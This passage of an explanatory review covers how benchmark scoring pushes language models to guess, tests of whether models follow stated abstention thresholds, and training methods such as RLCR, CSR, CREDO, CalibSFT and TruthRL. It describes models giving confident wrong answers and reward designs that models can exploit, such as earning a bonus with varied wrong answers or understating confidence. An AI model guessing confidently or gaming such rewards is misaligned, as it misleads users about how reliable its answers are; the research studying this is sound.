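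GPT-5-mini, the successor to o4-mini, abstained often and made far fewer errors, but its accuracy was slightly lower. When Kalai and colleagues stated the scoring rule in the question, GPT-5-mini became the more accurate of the two, so its lower accuracy had apparently come from abstention rather than weaker knowledge. A developer can therefore greatly reduce guessing from one generation to the next, and the newer model can still look worse in a table of accuracy scores.

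Larger models from the same period still guessed too much. In the *Nature* experiment, all four frontier models scored below zero when each wrong answer lost 3 points and when it lost 9, so each would have done better by declining every question. This means that fewer than 75% of the answers each model gave were right at the 3-point penalty, and fewer than 90% at the 9-point penalty. The models were given the scoring rule and abstained more as the penalty rose, but they still answered too often. SimpleQA's questions were chosen for their difficulty, so these error rates are higher than an ordinary user would see.

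GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, illustrates why tests should report errors and abstentions separately. On AA-Omniscience, a knowledge test from Artificial Analysis, it had an accuracy of 57%, the highest of any model up to then. But according to the website Live in the Future, it gave a wrong answer nearly nine times out of ten when a question went beyond its knowledge. If that rate covers all the questions it didn't get right, it answered about 38% of the test wrongly and declined to answer about 5%.

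GPT-5-mini was a clear improvement on o4-mini, but GPT-5.5, a flagship model released later, achieved record accuracy while very rarely abstaining. The problem has therefore not shrunk steadily, but the two comparisons use different tests and models of different sizes, so they can't show whether guessing has become more or less common overall. Newer models have since succeeded GPT-5.5 and all four models in the *Nature* experiment.

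### Does benchmark scoring drive training?

A sceptic can accept the arithmetic but doubt that it explains much. Developers don't normally train on benchmark questions, and they have other reasons to care about false answers, such as customer complaints. OpenAI concedes in its summary of Kalai and colleagues' paper that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

Kalai and colleagues reply that developers indirectly optimise for benchmark scores throughout development, because they use them to choose data, architectures and algorithms. This is plausible, but the paper doesn't document any laboratory dropping a method for reducing hallucination because it lowered a benchmark score. Its experiment shows only what a developer focused on accuracy would prefer. GPT-5-mini is a small piece of evidence against their claim, because OpenAI released it even though it often abstained, which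 lowered its accuracy.

The objection is much weaker for RLVR, where the scoring rule is itself the reward and Shi and colleagues measured refusals before and after applying it. Still, changing the benchmarks would remove one pressure towards guessing and leave others. Reward models in RLHF penalise hedging for reasons unrelated to benchmarks, and supervised examples can teach a model to answer whether or not it has the relevant information.

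### Do models follow a stated rule?

The open-rubric proposal also assumes that a model can compare its own chance of being right with the threshold in the question. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this with questions from TriviaQA and PopQA on 12 checkpoints, three from each of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon stated the rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording and, in some runs, added a line telling the model to reply only with its answer or with "I abstain". The table shows how often models abstained.

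| Model | No rule or added line | Rule, threshold 50% → 90% | Rule and added line, threshold 50% → 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the 12 checkpoints | 4% | 24% → 19% | 93% → 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B, final version | 12% | 80% → 68% | 97% → 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B, final version | 2% | 8% → 3% | 82% → 78% |
| Qwen3-14B | 7% | 19% → 19% | 63% → 66% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 9% | 66% → 66% | 79% → 80% |

With the rule alone, a stricter threshold slightly reduced abstention on average, when it should have increased it. With the added line, the threshold made almost no difference. The line itself raised average abstention from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 75%. Other changes in wording also had more effect than the threshold did. At the same 75%, two paraphrases of the rule gave abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

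Declining almost every question would still follow the rule if a model had less than a 50% chance of being right on nearly all of them. To check, Moon asked each checkpoint whether its answer was true and used questions with known answers to convert the response into a calibrated probability. A simple program then gave the model's answer only when this probability exceeded the threshold. With the threshold at 50%, the program answered 46% of the questions and was right on 71% of those, whereas the checkpoints with the added line answered only 7%. Those checkpoints had therefore been declining many questions that were worth answering.

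The checkpoints also struggled to decide when to abstain even when they didn't have to estimate their own accuracy. Moon showed them one of their own answers, told them how likely it was to be right, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Qwen3-14B did much better, at 0.46, but its abstention on real questions barely changed with the threshold. Evidently, a model that can apply the rule to a supplied probability won't necessarily apply it to its own answers.

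When the threshold is applied outside the model, a stricter rule never leads to more answers, but the score may not improve. This method clearly beat the added line at 50%, but its advantage at 75% was uncertain. When Moon calibrated the probabilities on TriviaQA and used them on PopQA, which has more obscure subjects, the program scored worse at 75% than it would have by declining every question.

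Moon also fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B to follow the rule, using examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. The resulting model answered 31% of questions at the 50% threshold but only 17% at a more lenient 30%, which it hadn't seen in training. A version trained with four thresholds answered more often when the threshold was lower, with 64% answered at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%. But adding "Keep your reply to a few words" to a question with a 75% threshold made this version answer 93% of the time.

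These models are much smaller than the four in the *Nature* experiment, which did respond somewhat to the stated penalties. Moon cites another study in which large models also responded in the right direction but did not fully follow the rule. GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

The results weaken the case for having users add a stated threshold to their prompts. They are less of a problem for the proposal to use thresholds in benchmarks, which is meant to reward developers for building models that comply, even if their current models don't. But such a benchmark would have to report more than how often a model abstains. Moon's checkpoints reached 91% abstention because of one line about the format of the reply, and only a comparison across thresholds showed that the number in the rule wasn't affecting their behavior.

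## Training that restores calibration or teaches a model to abstain

To decide sensibly when to abstain, a model must be able to estimate how likely its answer is to be correct. Temperature scaling can correct the general level of those estimates, but it can't identify which answers are more reliable. Several groups have therefore changed the training itself to reward either accurate confidence or the words "I don't know".

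### A reward for honest confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, modified RLVR so that a model reasons, answers, and then states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses the reward

$$R=z-(q-z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

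$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

The last term disappears when the model states its answer's true chance of being right, and the remaining $p^2$ is largest for the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right. Stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.20. Switching to an answer with a 40% chance and stating 40% gives 0.16.

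The reward needs the correctness term because a model scored only on the squared gap could avoid every penalty by giving an absurd answer with zero confidence. The choice of scoring rule matters too. If log loss replaced the squared gap, an answer given with an accurate 60% confidence would earn $0.6-0.673$, or about −0.07, on average, which is less than the 0 earned by the absurd answer. Damani and colleagues prove that the method works with any suitably bounded proper scoring rule, which excludes log loss.

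RLCR still gives a model no incentive to abstain. If a guess has a 5% chance of being right and the model reports that confidence, its expected reward is 0.0025. "I don't know" counts as a wrong answer and earns at most 0. The model therefore learns to guess and report low confidence, and the reader has to decide whether to use the answer.

The researchers trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each of which requires information from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from many questions so that the model would often lack the information it needed to answer. They then tested it on six other datasets, including ones on trivia, science and mathematics.

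| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | HotpotQA: ECE, AUROC | Other datasets: accuracy | Other datasets: ECE, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53, 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40, 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37, 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46, 0.50 |
| RLVR with a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07, 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24, 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03, 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21, 0.68 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR nearly eliminated expected calibration error (ECE) while sacrificing about one point of accuracy. The improvement carried over only partly to the other datasets, where an ECE of 0.21 means that stated confidence was still off by about 21 points on average. RLVR lowered ECE on HotpotQA, where accuracy rose by 23 points, but raised it on the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed.

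In a second experiment, which trained the model on mathematics problems, RLCR reached an ECE of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for RLVR. A short round of SFT beforehand, on 500 examples with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1, improved calibration further but significantly reduced accuracy outside mathematics. Damani and colleagues tentatively attribute this drop to forgetting.

### Rewarding agreement among samples

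Four methods from 2026 each change a different part of this recipe. In *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that stated confidence is unstable. A Llama model trained with RLCR often stated different confidence scores in responses that gave the same answer. Their method, CSR, trains the agreement among samples instead of a stated score.

During CSR training, the model answers each question eight times. A right answer earns an extra reward equal to the share of the other seven that agree with it, and a wrong answer earns the share that disagree. If five answers are right, each earns $4/7$. If the other three all give the same wrong name, each of those earns $5/7$, but if they give three different wrong names, each earns 1. CSR thus directly discourages the rigid errors that Huang and colleagues found in tuned models, which kept repeating the same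 wrong name.

This extra reward is useless without the ordinary reward for correctness. When the researchers removed the correctness reward, accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 19% to about 3% within 2,000 examples, because a model can earn the extra reward by giving varied wrong answers.

CSR also lacks the guarantee that RLCR has, so the support for it comes from its measured results. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and the first has a 60% chance of being right. If the model gives the first answer in a share $s$ of its samples, the expected bonus is $0.4+0.2s$. Both the bonus and the correctness reward are highest when the model always gives the first answer, which would produce 100% agreement but only 60% accuracy.

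Averaged over four datasets, ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.108 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.259 to 0.111 in Qwen2.5-7B, while AUROC rose by at least 0.08 in both. Average accuracy stayed within two points of RLVR's. The drawback is that using the confidence after training takes extra computation, because the researchers sampled 16 answers per question and used another language model to compare them.

### Reading the number without writing it

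Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, keep a single confidence score but don't have the model write it as text. They reserve two tokens, H and L, and after the model has answered and discussed its uncertainty, they compute

$$c=\frac{P(\mathrm H)}{P(\mathrm H)+P(\mathrm L)}.$$

When a model writes its confidence as a number, that number is a random sample, so reinforcement learning can only raise or lower the chance of writing it again. The ratio $c$ is a smooth function of the model's weights, so the CREDO method can reduce its squared error directly by gradient descent. The target for $c$ combines whether this solution was right with how often the model solved the problem, as in Ma and colleagues' DCPO. CREDO also gives more weight to solutions whose outcome differed most from the model's expectation.

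Models that write out their confidence tend to reuse a few numbers. On programming problems, a model trained with RLCR offered only 12 usable thresholds for deciding which answers to accept, while CREDO offered 932. The finer scores also separated correct answers from incorrect ones better. Among the more confident half of Qwen3-8B's mathematical answers, 98.6% were correct with CREDO, 95.2% with RLCR and 92.7% with ordinary GRPO. In programming, the figures were 88.5%, 80.9% and 79.7%. Part of this advantage comes from better answers overall, since CREDO was also the most accurate method in both subjects.

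### Preparing the model before reinforcement learning

A reward can reinforce only what a model already does sometimes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found that three models without calibration training gave a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses. They prove that the training signal to raise or lower the probability of a confidence value shrinks in proportion to how often the model writes that value. After RLCR, Qwen3-8B still relied on a few high confidence values. Its accuracy was 39.1 points lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7 points lower.

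Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model writes 50 responses to each question, and each response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the outcome of that response (100% if right, 0% if wrong). If the model solves a problem 60% of the time, its right solutions get a target of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. The researchers balance the data so that every target appears equally often. They train the model's confidence on all responses but its reasoning only on correct ones, so that it doesn't learn to imitate its mistakes.

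Starting reinforcement learning from CalibSFT improved average ECE and AUROC for all five methods in the study, on both mathematical and general questions. CalibSFT alone lowered ECE on general questions from 0.469 to 0.255 but also lowered AUROC from 0.657 to 0.612. The model was less overconfident, but its confidence did not separate correct answers from wrong ones any better.

### Confidence in the reasoning

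Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, ask the model for two numbers, its confidence $c_a$ in the answer and its confidence $c_r$ in the reasoning that led there. They subtract a further penalty from the RLCR reward:

$$\begin{cases}\lambda_{\mathrm{pos}}(c_a-c_r)^2 & \text{if the answer is right,}\\ \lambda_{\mathrm{neg}}\,c_r^2 & \text{if it is wrong.}\end{cases}$$

The penalty discourages a model from being sure of an answer while doubting its own argument, but it also rewards the model for understating its confidence. With both weights set to 1, a model with a 60% chance of being right would earn the most reward on average by stating 48%. Smaller weights would have a smaller effect. Understatement can lower ECE in a model that is overconfident on unfamiliar subjects, but it doesn't help the model rank its answers by how likely they are to be right. The results for Qwen2.5-7B fit this account.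 Outside mathematics, ECE fell from 0.20 with RLCR to 0.16 with RL-ARC, but AUROC was 0.54 with both, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

The table compares three of the methods with RLVR and RLCR on subjects outside their training data. The figures for the CSR study are averages calculated from its published results.

| Study and model | Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
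| Yu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR | 36.6% | 0.243 | 0.764 |
| | RLCR | 40.5% | 0.187 | 0.686 |
| | CSR | 35.7% | 0.109 | 0.848 |
| Wang, Luo and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| | RLCR | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
| | CalibSFT, then RLCR | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| Lee and Lee, Qwen3-8B | RLVR | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| | RLCR | 51.0% | 0.22 | 0.66 |
| | RL-ARC | 51.6% | 0.17 | 0.69 |

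Each new method has been tested mainly by the people who proposed it, and the studies used different questions, so the table doesn't show which is best. The first comparison is also uneven because CSR and RLVR used 16 samples per question, while RLCR used one stated number.

RLCR has stronger support, since four other groups have tried it. All four found a lower average ECE than with RLVR, although they had good reason to present RLCR as the strongest existing method. Their results gave less support to the claim that it doesn't reduce accuracy. On the subjects used in training, its accuracy ranged from 1.2 points above RLVR's to 7.4 points below. The theorem applies to a model that has fully optimised the reward, which a real training run may not achieve.

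Puri and colleagues, a group that overlaps with RLCR's developers, extended the method so that a model gives several answers, each with its own confidence. For a feverish patient who is coughing blood, it might list tuberculosis at 40%, pneumonia at 30% and bronchitis at 30%. These lists contained 0.77 correct diagnoses on average, compared with 0.65 in three separate replies from an ordinary RLCR model. But the first diagnosis on the list was right only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the ordinary model's single answer.

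### Is it still enough to ask?

This training would be unnecessary if assistants could already state their confidence accurately. *Just Ask for Calibration* found that the confidence stated by the 2023 assistants it tested was generally better calibrated than the probabilities they assigned to their answers, but smaller models trained with RLVR have not shown the same advantage.

| Model after RLVR, and test | Stated confidence: ECE, AUROC | Answer-token probability: ECE, AUROC |
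|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | 0.37, 0.50 | 0.36, 0.72 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 0.40, 0.45 | 0.41, 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 0.32, 0.66 | 0.29, 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B, other subjects | 0.48, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.50 |

The first row comes from Damani and colleagues and the others from Lee and Lee. Both measures were badly overconfident, and in three of the four rows the token probabilities ranked answers better. But in reasoning models, the reasoning has usually determined the final answer before the model writes it, so the answer's tokens are nearly certain whether or not the reasoning was sound.

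Some of the information missing from a model's stated confidence is still present in the probabilities of the digits it could have written. Fan and colleagues averaged all the digits a GRPO-trained model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. On mathematics, this raised AUROC from 0.775 to 0.864 with no further training, although ECE barely improved.

These tests don't contradict the 2023 result, which covered assistants trained with RLHF whose stated confidence was rescaled with a temperature. But they mean a developer can't assume that a reasoning model's stated confidence is a better signal than token probabilities. After RLCR, stated confidence on HotpotQA was far better calibrated than the RLVR model's token probabilities, though it ranked answers slightly less well (0.69 against 0.72).

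### Teaching a model to say "I don't know"

A well-calibrated confidence score lets a developer decide after training how sure the model must be before its answer reaches the user, whereas abstention training sets that threshold during training. R-Tuning, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024, finds questions the model can't answer and uses supervised fine-tuning to teach it to reply that it doesn't know. Gekhman and colleagues tried a similar relabelling.

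In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with their own version of R-Tuning, in which they relabelled every question that the model failed in all 256 attempts. TruthRL uses GRPO with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model has more than a 50% chance of being right.

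TruthRL's middle reward for abstaining changes when GRPO encourages abstention. In the earlier example with two right answers, three wrong ones and three abstentions, right-or-wrong scoring gave abstaining the same negative advantage as an error. With TruthRL's rewards, the group's average reward is −0.125 and abstaining has a positive advantage of 0.16. If three answers had been right and two wrong, abstaining would have had an advantage of −0.16, and training would have discouraged it.

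The table shows the percentages of right, wrong and declined answers from Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over four question sets.

| Training | From memory: right, wrong, declined | With retrieved documents: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1, 53.1, 14.8 | 37.7, 54.1, 8.2 |
| SFT on the correct answers | 24.8, 75.2, 0 | 41.1, 58.9, 0 |
| R-Tuning | 19.9, 33.5, 46.6 | 40.1, 48.8, 11.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, right or wrong | 36.7, 63.3, 0 | 52.2, 47.7, 0.1 |
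| TruthRL | 31.0, 20.5, 48.5 | 44.4, 18.8, 36.8 |

When the model answered from memory, TruthRL reduced wrong answers by about 33 per 100 questions and right answers by one. Almost all of the improvement came from more abstention, and none came from added knowledge. R-Tuning removed fewer wrong answers and lost 12 right ones. In Qwen2.5-7B, TruthRL reduced right answers by four per 100 questions and R-Tuning by 13, although R-Tuning left slightly fewer wrong answers.

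When the model was given documents, TruthRL did make it more accurate. But rewarding answers only for being right or wrong raised accuracy twice as much, so the gain came from learning to use the documents. TruthRL achieved about half that gain, with far fewer errors. The abstract's headline figures come from this easier setting, where hallucination fell from 43.5% to 19.4% and the truthfulness score rose from 5.3% to 37.2%.

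The model still answered too often on MuSiQue, the hardest of the four sets. When answering from memory, it gave twice as many wrong answers as right ones, so it would have scored better by declining every question.

### How much should abstaining earn?

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) kept the rewards of +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, but varied the reward $r$ for "I don't know". If the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering has an expected reward of $2p-1$, so the model should answer only when $2p-1>r$, or $p>(1+r)/2$. They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

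| Reward for abstaining | Chance needed to answer | Granite 3.3 2B: right, wrong, declined | Qwen3-4B: right, wrong, declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 44.8, 48.6, 6.6 | 65.4, 27.3, 7.3 |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1, 50.8, 0 | 60.6, 39.3, 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4, 46.4, 7.0 | 60.0, 33.3, 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15.0, 6.0, 78.0 | 55.7, 27.0, 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0, 0, 100 | 48.0, 10.3, 41.0 |

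The first setting gives no reason to abstain, because abstaining earns −0.5 and so, on average, does a random choice among four options. Neither model abstained there. In the setting with a 65% threshold, Granite abstained on every question. It was right about half the time, so if it couldn't tell its right answers from its wrong ones, always abstaining was the best response to that threshold.

Qwen3-4B was more selective, but it lost many right answers. At a reward of 0.3, it gave 17 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions than before training, and also 17 fewer right ones. At a reward of 0, it lost about 10 right answers and made as many errors as before. Jha and colleagues describe moderate rewards as reducing errors "without severe accuracy degradation", but these figures don't support that for Qwen. The test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

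On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never abstained before training, so reinforcement learning alone had no abstentions to reward and left the abstention rate at zero. CalibSFT addresses the same obstacle for low confidence. Teaching abstention first with R-Tuning gave reinforcement learning abstentions to reward, but the model then abstained too often. With $r=-0.5$, it declined 44% of the problems, and compared with the untrained model it lost 25 right answers per 100 problems while avoiding 20 wrong ones. The researchers attribute this to the supervised stage, after which about 60% of the model's replies were "I don't know".

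### Rewards for factual text

A single reward for abstaining doesn't suit a biography, which contains many claims. In *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues instead used DPO to train a model toward the more truthful of its own texts. They estimated truthfulness either by checking claims against a reference or from the model's confidence in them, which requires no outside source.

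A model can raise its percentage of true claims just by making fewer claims, so the numbers of true and false claims matter too. When Lin and colleagues used a similar method, their model gained about one correct fact per biography and lost about one false one, so it made about as many claims as before. The model had written the preferred texts itself, so it probably learned to produce facts it already stored a little more reliably. More than half of its claims were still false.
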